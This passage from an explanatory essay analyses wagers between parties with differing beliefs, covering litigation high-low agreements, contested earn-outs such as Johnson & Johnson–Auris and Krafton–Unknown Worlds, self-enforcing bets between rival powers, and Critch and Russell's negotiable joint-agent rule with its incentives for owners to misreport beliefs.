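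D² ÷ 4R.

The second figure exceeds the first by (D − 2R)² ÷ 4R, which is never negative. The two sides go to trial when the joint value of a trial is greater than their legal costs, so allowing contingent contracts can turn settlements into trials but never the reverse.

In an example from an earlier draft, *Contracting on Litigation* (Spier and Prescott, 2018), the plaintiff expects an average award of $90,000 and the defendant expects $50,000. D is $40,000, and R is also $40,000 given the draft's figures for risk. Without a contract, a trial has no joint value and the case settles. With the best contract, the defendant buys half of the plaintiff's claim for a fixed payment. A trial is then worth $10,000 to them jointly, so they will go to trial if it costs less than that.

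Outside investors make trials more likely still. Suppose investors who are indifferent to risk expect an average award of $80,000. The plaintiff sells them three-quarters of the claim at that price and keeps a quarter. The defendant can buy insurance at the same price, but expects an award of only $50,000, so it insures a quarter of its possible loss. When the two sides contracted with each other, the defendant had to carry as much risk as the plaintiff kept. With investors, each side can choose how much risk to carry, and the trial's joint value rises to $12,500. If a trial costs $11,000, the two sides will go to trial only if they can deal with investors.

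In each case, the problem is that the contract pays according to the verdict, which requires a trial. A and B had the same problem with a bet on who would win their fight.

Spier and Prescott have no direct proof that this happens in practice, but the New York records are suggestive. About 18% of the cases with a high-low agreement or a cap later settled completely, compared with about 31% of the others. The contracts may not have caused this difference, since people who don't expect to settle have more reason to sign one. Parties can still settle after signing, and in the insurance records, about 60% of the claims with an agreement settled before anyone ruled on them.

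High-low agreements can also make a trial cheaper, because the two sides have less at stake. In a simple model by Prescott and colleagues, each side can improve its chances by spending more on its case, and its spending rises with the square of the gap between the possible payments. Narrowing the gap from 100 to 56 would cut spending by more than two-thirds. This could offset some of the cost of holding extra trials. Bringing in investors doesn't save money in the same way, because each side and its investors together still have the full award at stake.

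A and B would save more by betting on an outside event, such as the harvest in the earlier examples, for which their estimates were also 80% and 30%. If the harvest doesn't otherwise affect them, they could drop the lawsuit and agree that B will pay A 81 after a good harvest and 25 after a bad one. This is the same bet as before without the trial, so each is better off by the 5 it would have spent in court. A values the contract at 63.7, and to B it is as bad as a certain loss of 49.1. They would still need a court to enforce the contract, and it might refuse because it considers the bet gambling.

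Parties who want a ruling on their actual dispute can still reduce the cost by choosing arbitration over trial. In the insurance records, 99 high-low agreements ended in a ruling, and about 70 of those went to arbitration.

### Making the loser pay the costs

In most American courts, each side pays its own legal costs whoever wins. Donohue (1991), in *Opting for the British Rule*, considered the idea that litigants could agree on a different rule, such as making the loser pay both sides' costs.

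Litigants who are optimistic about winning should like this rule. If each side has costs of 5, the loser pays 10. A thinks it has a 20% chance of losing, so it expects to pay 2 instead of 5. B thinks its own chance of losing is 30%, so it expects to pay 3. Each expects to save money, although together they will still spend 10. The rule adds a bet of 10 to the trial, and because their estimates of A's chance of winning differ by 50 percentage points (80% versus 30%), they jointly expect to gain 5 from it.

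Donohue noted that there was little evidence of people doing this. Spier and Prescott add that business contracts often include such a rule from the start, but that people rarely adopt one after a dispute has begun. One explanation is that such a rule makes the trial riskier, whereas a high-low agreement makes it safer. If most litigants already have more at stake than they would like, they will want a high-low agreement rather than a rule that raises the stakes.

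### Paying for a company later

Companies also bet on each other's prospects when they merge. When First Union offered to buy the bank BancFlorida in 1994, it promised 0.669 of its own shares for each BancFlorida share, as long as its share price stayed between $41.875 and $44.875. Outside that range, BancFlorida's shareholders would receive shares worth $28 or $30. Prescott and colleagues point out that this arrangement, called a collar, works like a high-low agreement. The two companies could disagree about First Union's prospects and still limit their risk. They could also check the result easily, because First Union's share price was published every day.

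An *earn-out* makes part of a company's price depend on how the business does after the sale. Suppose a company has a new product that would be worth 100 to a buyer if it succeeded but only 50 to the current owners. The owners think it has an 80% chance of success, so they want at least 40 for it. The buyer thinks it has a 30% chance and will pay at most 30. They can't agree on a fixed price, but both would accept a promise to pay 60 if the product succeeds. The owners expect to receive 48, and the buyer expects a net gain of 12.

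After the sale, though, the buyer runs the company. If it can miss the target by delaying the product for a few months, and the delay costs it 20, it can save 40 by doing so. Eliaz and Spiegler's limit applies, so the payment can't safely be larger than the buyer's cost of tampering with the result. A court that punishes tampering can raise this limit, but it has to find out what happened and decide whether the contract allowed it.

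#### Johnson & Johnson and Auris

In February 2019, Johnson & Johnson agreed to buy Auris Health, which was developing surgical robots. Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, describe the deal and the dispute that followed. Johnson & Johnson paid $3.4 billion in cash and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones between 2020 and 2024. It also promised to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones, which the contract defined as the efforts Johnson & Johnson usually made for its own "priority medical device products".

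Within weeks of completing the purchase, Johnson & Johnson made one of the robots, iPlatform, compete with its own robot, Verb. iPlatform won, but the company then merged the two projects and used iPlatform for parts for Verb. It also dropped a plan to get approval for simple operations first, stopped rewarding employees for reaching some of the milestones, and eventually shelved iPlatform. The other Auris robot, Monarch, stayed on the market but missed its deadlines, and Johnson & Johnson paid none of the $2.35 billion.

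The former shareholders sued, and in 2024 a Delaware judge awarded them more than $1 billion. Part of the case concerned the wording of the first iPlatform milestone, which required a type of regulatory approval called 510(k). This is usually the quickest route and is for devices similar to one already on the market. The regulator later decided that iPlatform had to go through De Novo, a process for new kinds of devices. The judge ruled that Johnson & Johnson should have pursued De Novo approval and treated it as meeting the milestone. According to *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, $300 million of the award related to the payment for this milestone.

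On January 12, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the ruling in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). The court held that judges may fill a gap in a contract only for events the parties could not have anticipated. The regulator had been signalling a change in policy, and the contract left the risk of such developments with the Auris shareholders. If they had wanted another type of approval to count, they should have asked for it during negotiations.

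The court upheld most of the rest. The later iPlatform milestones still required 510(k) approval, and iPlatform could have qualified for it once it had its first De Novo approval. Johnson & Johnson argued that the contract let it consider ten other factors when deciding how much effort to make. The court replied that these factors could not excuse it from treating iPlatform as a priority. The contract defined "commercially reasonable efforts" specifically enough for the judges to compare Johnson & Johnson's treatment of iPlatform with its much better treatment of Velys, its own robot for orthopaedic surgery.

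The court also upheld a finding of fraud over a $100 million milestone for Monarch. Johnson & Johnson's chief executive had presented this milestone as almost certain, without mentioning that a patient had recently died in a study of a device the milestone depended on. Johnson & Johnson used this private information to get Auris to accept a conditional payment instead of cash, so this part of the deal did not depend on different priors. A seller has reason to ask why a buyer who calls a milestone certain would rather not pay for it up front.

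Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders, reports that the lower court entered a final judgment of about $811 million on January 26, 2026. The shareholders won most of the judge's original award, but it took almost seven years from the deal.

#### Krafton and Unknown Worlds

In 2021, the South Korean game publisher Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, which made the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus up to $250 million if the studio met financial targets. In 2025, Krafton fired the studio's chief executive, Ted Gill, and its two founders, saying they had neglected their duties. The three sued, claiming that Krafton had fired them and delayed *Subnautica 2* to avoid the extra payment.

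In March 2026, a Delaware judge ruled largely in their favour. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger) describes Krafton as trying to "engineer its way out" of the earn-out. The evidence included a chatbot conversation. The judge found that Krafton's chief executive feared he had signed a "pushover" contract and asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to take over the studio (Fortune, 2026).

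The judge ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill and gave the studio more time to meet its targets. To award damages, she would have had to estimate how well the game would have sold without Krafton's interference. The extension gave the studio another chance to settle the bet by selling the game. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported that the two sides had later reached a settlement under which Gill agreed to leave.

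These lawsuits show how earn-outs can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because nobody has a reason to sue over an earn-out that is paid on time. In both cases, the sellers could also afford a long lawsuit and had the evidence to win it. A seller with a smaller claim or less evidence might have given up.

### When nobody can agree on what happened

Bettors can dispute a result even when neither has tampered with the event. In 2025, traders on the prediction market Polymarket exchanged more than $200 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Polymarket leaves disputed results to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, and they decided that the bet's condition had not been met.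 Critics objected that token holders can also bet on the markets they judge.

A and B could have the same problem with their harvest. If the crop is good in the north and poor in the south, each may believe it has won, and they will again dispute most of the resource, with both expecting to be proved right. They could reduce this risk by betting on a figure that someone else already publishes for other reasons, such as the total weight of grain sold at a particular market. They should also decide beforehand who will rule on the result if that figure is late or never appears.

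## Why the loser of a wager would pay

Delbert Sanders could count on his $1.5 million because a court would have made the defendants pay it. A and B may have no court to enforce their bet. If A loses, it still has its army, so it will pay only if it would rather accept what it has left after paying than fight.

The harvest contract described earlier fails this test. It gave A 91 after a good harvest and 11 after a bad one. A bad harvest is no evidence about either army, so A would still give itself an 80% chance of winning and value a fight at 70. It would fight rather than hand over 89 and keep 11. After a good harvest, B would also fight, because it values a fight at 60 and the contract would leave it with 9. Both can foresee this, so the contract is worthless to them.

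### Bets that enforce themselves

Baliga and Sjöström call a division *self-enforcing* if each side prefers its share to a war. The two sides in their model agree on the odds of winning. A and B don't, so each will compare its share with its fighting value by its own beliefs at that moment. Let p′ be A's estimate of its own chance of winning once the result of the bet is known, and let r′ be B's estimate of its own. As before, c and d are the costs of fighting as fractions of the resource. A will keep to the agreement if its share is at least p′ − c, and B will keep to it if A's share is at most 1 − r′ + d. Some division satisfies both only if

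p′ + r′ − 1 ≤ c + d.

This is the condition for an ordinary settlement, but it now has to hold after every possible result. For A and B the limit is 0.2, and they start at 0.5. A result that doesn't change their opinions about the fight leaves them at 0.5, so a bet on an unrelated event can't work, whatever its odds or stakes.

Two sides that were only slightly optimistic would already have a bargaining range, and they could make A's share within that range depend on the harvest. But they could also simply agree on a fixed division.

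A test of military strength can work because its result is evidence about the fight. Suppose A and B agree that a test is 90% accurate, meaning that whichever side would win the fight has a 90% chance of winning the test. If A wins the test, Bayes' rule raises its estimate of its own chance in the fight from 80% to

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 97.3%.

The same calculation raises B's estimate of A's chance from 30% to about 79.4%. The gap between A's and B's estimates, which equals p′ + r′ − 1, is now about 0.18. The table gives the results for this test and for one that is 95% accurate.

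| Accuracy | Winner of the test | A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Gap | Shares for A that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | A | 97.3% | 79.4% | 0.18 | 87.3 to 89.4 |
| 90% | B | 30.8% | 4.5% | 0.26 | none |
| 95% | A | 98.7% | 89.1% | 0.10 | 88.7 to 99.1 |
| 95% | B | 17.4% | 2.2% | 0.15 | 7.4 to 12.2 |

When the test is 90% accurate, peace fails if B wins the wager. A still thinks it has a 31% chance of winning a fight, so it wants at least 20.8, but B will offer at most 14.5. A win for B is harder to settle than a win for A because A started out more confident than B. Both results can lead to peace only if the test is at least about 93% accurate.

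With the 95% test, they could agree that A will get 95 if it wins and 10 if it loses. A gives itself a 77% chance of winning the test, so it expects about 75. B puts A's chance at 32%, so B expects about 63. Both expect to do better than by fighting immediately. A's fighting value before the test is the average of its two possible fighting values after it, weighted by how likely A thinks each result is. So if A will get at least its fighting value after either result, it must also expect at least its fighting value beforehand. The same is true of B.

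Without someone to enforce the result, the winner can no longer take everything. If B won the 95% test and took the whole resource, A would have nothing to lose by starting a fight that it still values at 7.4.

A and B also have to agree about how accurate the test is. Disagreement about the test can help when a wager is enforceable, but without enforcement, a loser who doubts the test won't pay. Suppose B thinks the test is 95% accurate and A thinks it is 80% accurate. If B wins the wager, A's estimate of its own chance falls only to 50%, so A wants at least 40, but B will leave it at most 12.2.

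War is indisputably a relevant test of who would win a war, and in Smith and Stam's model, battles eventually make a settlement possible. A mock battle could also make a settlement possible, with less destruction, but only if it convinced the losing side almost as much as a real battle would.

### When both sides agree about the odds

A test can make beliefs converge, but this doesn't always make peace possible. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more certain about what kind of adversary they faced. This made war more likely, because they were unwilling to satisfy an adversary of that kind.

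The condition for a self-enforcing bet assumes that each side's strength stays the same after the loser pays and that neither gains by attacking first. Fearon described three commitment problems that arise when these assumptions fail.

#### One side will be stronger later

Suppose the resource yields 100 a year, and fighting would permanently destroy a fifth of that income. A and B agree that A has an even chance of winning this year and will have an 80% chance from next year on. If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 a year. A would promise B 40 a year permanently, which would leave A with 60. But from next year A can expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 a year by fighting, so it won't settle for 60, and B will get at most 36 a year. Even if A offers B the entire 100 for the first year, B does better to attack at once if the income will last more than 16 years.

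Powell generalised this. The parties will fight if the amount one of them can secure by fighting grows by more than the whole surplus from peace. In the example, the amount A can secure by fighting rises by 24 a year, and peace saves only 20.

Fearon stresses that a side in B's position doesn't attack because it expects A to attack later. It attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks that nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it was hardly worth proposing. (He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one.)

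The same problem affects any wager that the loser pays off over many years. Before accepting such a bet, B has to ask how strong A will be when the later payments fall due.

Better information may not solve this, as civil wars show. According to Powell, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, although the fighters usually understand each other's strength well after the first few years. Baliga and Sjöström cite Barbara Walter's explanation that rebels normally have to disarm to settle. Disarming makes the government relatively stronger, so the rebels have reason to doubt that it will keep its promises.

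Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the simplest models, a war eliminates one side, so nobody is left to break a promise. *The Armed Peace* instead models war as a series of battles, with opportunities to settle throughout.

#### Attacking first is an advantage

Fearon compares the second problem to that of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a man who has been killed can't retaliate.

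If A and B agreed that whoever attacked first had a 65% chance of winning, and that the odds were otherwise even, each would want at least 55 to refrain from attacking, so no division of 100 could satisfy both. In general, no peaceful division is safe if attacking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs, which here equal 20 percentage points.

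Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large. The European leaders of 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages more often raise the risk of war by narrowing the bargaining range. A narrower range could easily spoil a wager between A and B. After B wins the 95% test, the gap between their estimates is 0.15, and they can settle only if it is no more than 0.20. If the chance to attack first raised their estimates of their own prospects by more than about five percentage points in total, they could no longer settle.

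Powell treats this as another shift in power. A side that chooses to negotiate gives up its chance to strike first and gives that chance to its opponent.

#### Payment makes the winner stronger

The disputed resource may itself be a source of military strength. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights and the islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin demanded in 1939. The islands were tiny, but the Finns refused to give them up because they feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded.

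Baliga and Sjöström call this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. Their example uses the same costs of fighting as the dispute between A and B. Suppose both sides agree that B's chance of winning is 50% plus 0.4 percentage points for each unit of the resource it holds. If B holds 10 units, its chance is 54%, so a fight is worth 44 to B and 36 to A. If their strength were fixed, both would prefer any share for B between 44 and 64 to a fight.

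But suppose A has lost a wager and owes B 40. Once B collects, it will hold 50 and have a 70% chance of winning a fight. Fighting will then be worth 60 to B, more than it holds, so B will have a reason to attack. A would expect only 20 from that fight, so it does better to fight before paying. B wouldn't be content until it held about 67, and A would rather fight than let B have more than 64.

#### Leaders and armies

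Powell adds two complications. The first is that a leader who pays may lose office for it. Suppose A's leader controls 80% of what the country has while in office and gets 20% after losing office. A leader who pays has an even chance of staying in power, one who wins a war is sure to stay, and one who loses a war gets nothing. If A has a 60% chance of winning and fighting destroys a fifth of the resource, the country as a whole should accept any share above 48% of the original resource. Its leader would fight rather than accept less than about 77%, but B will concede no more than 68%, so they cannot reach a deal.

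The other is that a self-enforcing agreement lasts only while both sides can still fight, so both have to pay for armies. A decisive war might let the winner save that money. If A and B would spend 6 more on their armies in peace than after a war, the limit on the gap between their estimates falls from 0.20 to 0.14, and they can no longer settle after B wins the 95% test. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

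### Deposits and hostages

A and B could give their stakes to a third party before the event. This works for an ordinary bet because the loser no longer has the money. But A and B are betting on something that an army can seize. If the third party gave B its 89 after a bad harvest, A could still attack B, and the fight would still be worth 70 to A.

A would therefore have to deposit something else, which it would lose if it attacked. Under the harvest contract, A gains 59 by fighting after a bad harvest, so its deposit would have to be worth at least 59 to it. B gains 51 by fighting after a good harvest, so it would have to deposit at least 51. Together they would need to deposit 110, which is more than the disputed resource is worth.

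The third party couldn't return the deposits soon after the loser paid, since the loser could attack the next day. It would also have to protect the deposits from both A and B. A third party strong enough to do that could probably keep the deposits for itself, or impose a settlement without any bet.

Deposits are more useful when they supplement a good test. After B wins the 90% test, A wants 6.3 more than B will give. If A would lose a deposit worth 7 by attacking, they could settle.

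Borrowing the deposit creates the same commitment problem with the lender. Baliga and Sjöström point out that a rising power could borrow from an outsider to pay off a declining rival, but couldn't commit to repaying the loan.

A and B could also give each other hostages or collateral. The best hostage is worth a great deal to its owner and little to its holder. If B would like to keep what it holds, it has a reason to start a quarrel and claim that A broke the agreement. B must also be willing to harm the hostage or destroy the collateral if A attacks, even though this will no longer prevent the attack.

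Optimism also makes hostages a weaker deterrent, because a side that expects to win a war may expect to get its hostage back. Suppose A would lose its hostage only if it lost the war, and it thinks it has a 20% chance of losing. To deter A from attacking after a bad harvest, the hostage would have to be worth 59 ÷ 0.2 = 295 to it. If A were sure to lose the hostage by attacking, 59 would be enough.

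### Payment in stages

Ethelred's trap is easier to escape if A pays gradually. In Baliga and Sjöström's version, the resource yields a yearly income, and A increases B's share each year by just enough to keep B from attacking. If both sides value next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's, the earlier numbers imply that B's share would rise from 10% to about 17% in the first year and 24% in the second, then slowly approach 67%. B values this series of payments at 44% of the total, which is also what it expects from fighting now. A values the income it keeps at 56% of the total, compared with the 36% it expects from fighting.

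B must not use one payment to attack before the next arrives. It might be able to promise credibly not to attack for that short a time, or it might need a year to turn new resources into weapons. Otherwise, B could collect a payment and immediately use its added strength to attack.

B's strength also has to grow gradually. Fearon noted that this kind of war can happen only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the odds abruptly, as it might if it included a mountain pass. Powell found that the change must be fairly large when fighting does lasting damage. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resource, the transfer must raise B's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

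A bet on the harvest fails even if the loser pays in stages. Fighting is still worth 70 to A after a bad harvest, so A will stop paying when the next instalment would leave it with less than 70.

### Reputation

If A and B expect to bet again, the loser may pay to keep the arrangement going. Suppose they have a new dispute over 100 every year and would fight over it if they couldn't bet. The harvest contract is worth 75 a year to A, compared with 70 for fighting. After a bad harvest, A can gain 59 by refusing to pay, but it loses 5 in each later year. Even if A cares as much about later years as about this one, it takes 12 years for the loss to outweigh the gain, and for B it takes 11.

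After losing several bets in a run of bad harvests, A may also decide that its forecasts are poor and expect less from future bets. It will then see less value in continuing the arrangement just when it owes the most.

Reputation also gives the loser a reason to pay only if both sides could still bet again after a war. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of a rising power, a war permanently eliminates the loser. Caring more about the future then makes war more attractive, because the winner bears the losses from fighting once and keeps the whole resource from then on. Defaulting on a bet over a minor border district might only end a useful relationship, but if a country's survival is at stake, default could leave nobody to punish the defaulter.

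Paying may also invite new demands if A's other rivals can't tell whether it paid because it keeps its promises or because it was afraid to fight. Fearon notes that states sometimes fight to keep a reputation for toughness, because a concession in one dispute might encourage other rivals.

### Courts

A court can solve all these problems if it can force the loser to obey. Powell makes the same point about arbitration, which is of little use if the losing party can ignore the decision. No authority above the great powers can do this.

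A court without an army might still help if other countries would support whichever side it favoured. Suppose that A has lost the harvest bet, and that a third country will join B if A refuses to pay. If this reduces A's chance of winning a war from 80% to 20%, the value to A of fighting falls to 10, so A prefers to pay and keep its remaining 11. But the third country would have to be willing to go to war over someone else's bet. If it would rather stay out, A could ignore its promise to join B.

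A version of this problem also arises within countries. A constitution can protect a minority that has given up its weapons, but Baliga and Sjöström note that a later government may overturn those protections. A and B could instead give a joint agent control of the resource before they know the result, or, if they were AI systems, they might check each other's promises by reading each other's source code. Both methods have to take effect while each side still expects to gain from the bet.

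### Do people honour unenforced agreements?

People sometimes keep agreements that a purely self-interested player would break. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants could compete for a prize they could not divide in a costly contest, or let a coin toss decide who got it. Nothing bound them to respect the toss, but they often did and avoided the contest.

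In some versions of the experiment, participants had to pay to use the coin toss. Groups that chose to pay were much more likely to keep to the result. Paying may have shown each participant that the other meant to comply, or perhaps only people who already meant to comply chose to pay. But conflict was more common overall when participants had to pay for the toss than when it was free or the experimenters imposed it.

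This suggests that A and B might keep to an unenforced wager if the temptation to break it were small, especially if both had paid something to set it up. It is weak evidence about large temptations. A participant who lost the toss gave up a laboratory prize, whereas after a bad harvest A would have to give up most of the resource while still believing that it had an 80% chance of winning it all.

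## Agreements that give more to whoever predicts better

A wager settles one dispute, but A and B could instead hand a series of decisions to a single agent that acts for both, such as a joint company, a treaty commission or a shared AI system. They would have to tell it how much weight to give each one's interests when they conflict. If their priors differ, both can do better with weights that change as evidence comes in than with any fixed weights.

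### Fixed weights for a common prior

The classic argument for fixed weights comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. A planner chooses between gambles on behalf of a group. The planner and every member of the group rank gambles by expected utility, and the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. In Mongin's (1994) formulation, the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

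For a joint agent with two owners, the theorem means that an efficient policy maximises the expected value of

w<sub>A</sub>U<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>U<sub>B</sub>.

Efficient here means Pareto-optimal, judged by what each owner expects at the start. The owners bargain over the two weights then, and nothing the agent sees later changes them.

This depends on a common prior. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that everyone in Harsanyi's model faces the same lotteries with the same odds, so people can disagree only about what they want.

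### A bet over a cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) use a small example to show that fixed weights fail when priors differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon receive a cake. It can split the cake between them or give all of it to one of them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

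Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. So whatever the colour, Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if r is below 1/3, and they share if r is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two choices tie, and the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But then one of them never gets more than half a cake, so can't expect more than 20.

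Now suppose the robot starts with equal weights for Alice and Bob, then multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it sees. If the cake is red, Alice's and Bob's weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives it all to Alice. If the cake is green, the robot gives it all to Bob.

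The rule doesn't turn every disagreement into a bet. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, giving Alice all of a red cake would score 18, less than splitting it, so the robot would split it. The second half of a cake is worth less to each of them than the first, so they want to gamble on it only if they disagree strongly enough.

### Why the weights move

Critch and Russell's theorem covers any number of decisions and observations. (In an earlier paper, Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had derived the same rule alone.) The proof begins by allowing the agent to choose between policies at random. This lets A and B reach any average of two pairs of expected utilities that they can already reach. It follows that every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum

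w<sub>A</sub>E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub>] + w<sub>B</sub>E<sub>B</sub>[U<sub>B</sub>],

where each expectation uses that party's own prior.

Imagine a single decision-maker who believes that either the world works as A thinks and only A's utility counts, with probability w<sub>A</sub>, or the world works as B thinks and only B's utility counts, with probability w<sub>B</sub>. This decision-maker's expected utility equals the sum above, so an efficient policy for A and B is also the best policy for the imaginary decision-maker.

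That decision-maker would learn from experience by Bayes' rule. After observations o, its probability of being in A's world is proportional to w<sub>A</sub> times P<sub>A</sub>(o), the probability that A's prior gave to those observations. At every step it therefore chooses the action that maximises

w<sub>A</sub>P<sub>A</sub>(o)E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub> | o] + w<sub>B</sub>P<sub>B</sub>(o)E<sub>B</sub>[U<sub>B</sub> | o].

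The agent uses A's beliefs to judge what is good for A and B's beliefs to judge what is good for B. It multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party's prior assigned to what happened, P<sub>A</sub>(o) or P<sub>B</sub>(o). If A and B share a prior, these probabilities are always equal, so the parties' relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The theorem doesn't say that good forecasters deserve more. They get more because each party expected to be the better forecaster when it signed.

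### How fast the weights move

Suppose A and B share a resource that yields an income every year, and a joint agent divides the income after each harvest. A thinks each harvest has an 80% chance of being good, B thinks the chance is 30%, and both treat the years as independent. If each party's utility is the logarithm of its income, the agent gives each party a share of the income equal to its share of the total weight.

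A good harvest multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by 0.8/0.3, or 8/3. A bad one multiplies it by 0.2/0.7, or 2/7.

| Year | Harvest | A's weight relative to B's | A's share of the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | Good | 2.67 | 73% |
| 2 | Good | 7.11 | 88% |
| 3 | Bad | 2.03 | 67% |
| 4 | Bad | 0.58 | 37% |
| 5 | Good | 1.55 | 61% |
| 6 | Bad | 0.44 | 31% |

States could write this formula into a treaty and apply it to a published harvest figure without using a machine. The weights would have to determine shares of the income rather than votes on a commission, because whoever held more than half the votes would decide everything.

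Before the first harvest, A and B each expect to receive about 63% of that year's income, so both would sign. After ten years, A's weight is 209 times B's if eight harvests were good, as A expects, and B's weight is 339 times A's if three were good, as B expects.

The rule compares the two forecasters only with each other. If the true rate of good harvests is 60%, A is wrong by 20 percentage points and B by 30. After 100 years at that rate, A's weight is more than 6,000 times B's, although neither was a good forecaster.

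The shift is much smaller if both parties update their forecasts after each harvest. Suppose each party's initial view is only as firm as if it were based on ten past harvests, like the ten battles in the earlier example. Eight good harvests in the next ten then leave A with about 15 times B's weight instead of 209 times. If the true rate of good harvests is 60%, the ratio of A's weight to B's eventually settles at about 2.2, because the two forecasts become almost the same.

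### What the parties must know and accept

Critch and Russell assume that A and B have common knowledge of each other's priors, and that neither wants to revise its own after hearing the other's. They call this assumption critical. A and B can still learn from harvests, but they must have nothing left to learn from each other. If B changed its mind after hearing A's reasons, a policy based on B's old beliefs would no longer be efficient according to its new ones.

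Common knowledge also rules out lying, which the rule alone does not prevent. Critch and Russell later developed the idea with Nishant Desai in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). In the published NIPS reviews of that paper, one referee thought that the rule itself removed the problem of cheating, because a party gains by supplying an accurate model. But in the cake example, Alice can gain by lying. Suppose Bob reports honestly, but Alice, who is 90% sure of red, tells the robot she thinks the colours are equally likely. After a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.1, so Alice gets everything. After a green cake, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Splitting the cake then scores 28 and giving Bob all of it scores 27, so the robot splits it. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, and Bob expects 18, less than he would get from simply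 sharing.

If both tell this lie, the robot always splits the cake and each gets 20. So each does better by lying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both are honest than if both lie. Another referee doubted that people would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough.

The policy must also bind both parties. In the model, A and B choose it and do not intervene after that. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real owners usually keep some control over what they have built, and leave that case to future work.

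Finally, the parties have to accept the policy based on what they expect from it at the start. The referee who worried about stating beliefs thought that people often prefer a fairer arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one. Whoever loses the cake bet gets no cake because of its colour, and may find that hard to accept even after agreeing to the bet.

### When one party has lost

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell tested a simple agent of this kind on a grid. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and was sure every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and thought each move had a 20% chance of going astray.

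When moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2, then turned and headed for goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The second owner had given such a run a probability of only 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 17%, so the first owner's relative weight had grown sixfold. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so its weight fell permanently to zero.

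Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing owner would expect at each step, given its own beliefs. In the first run, this expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. They note that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

The loser can feel this temptation while still believing its own forecasts. After two good harvests, B's share is down to 12%. B still gives the next harvest only a 30% chance of being good, so it expects its share to rise to about 25% next year. If the weights were reset to equal, it would expect 63%. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, found a similar attitude in simulated markets, where wealth drifts towards better forecasters. A trader who loses ground through a wrong forecast blames bad luck and expects to own everything in the end. B can therefore demand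 new terms in good faith, and if it still has an army, it can back the demand with the threats described earlier.

The loser may also have been wrong about something that has nothing to do with its claims. Critch and Russell compare their rule to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, where the year matters only because the $100 depends on it. A joint agent that follows the theorem makes this kind of bet on every observation its owners disagree about.

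Small disagreements add up quickly. Suppose A and B answer a long list of unrelated yes-or-no questions, with A always 55% confident of one answer and B 55% confident of the other. If A's answer is right 55 times in the first 100, A's weight becomes about 7 times B's. After 1,000 questions at the same rate, it is about 500 million times B's, so B could lose its say over a shared river because its answers to trivia questions were slightly less accurate.

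### Limiting what a party can lose

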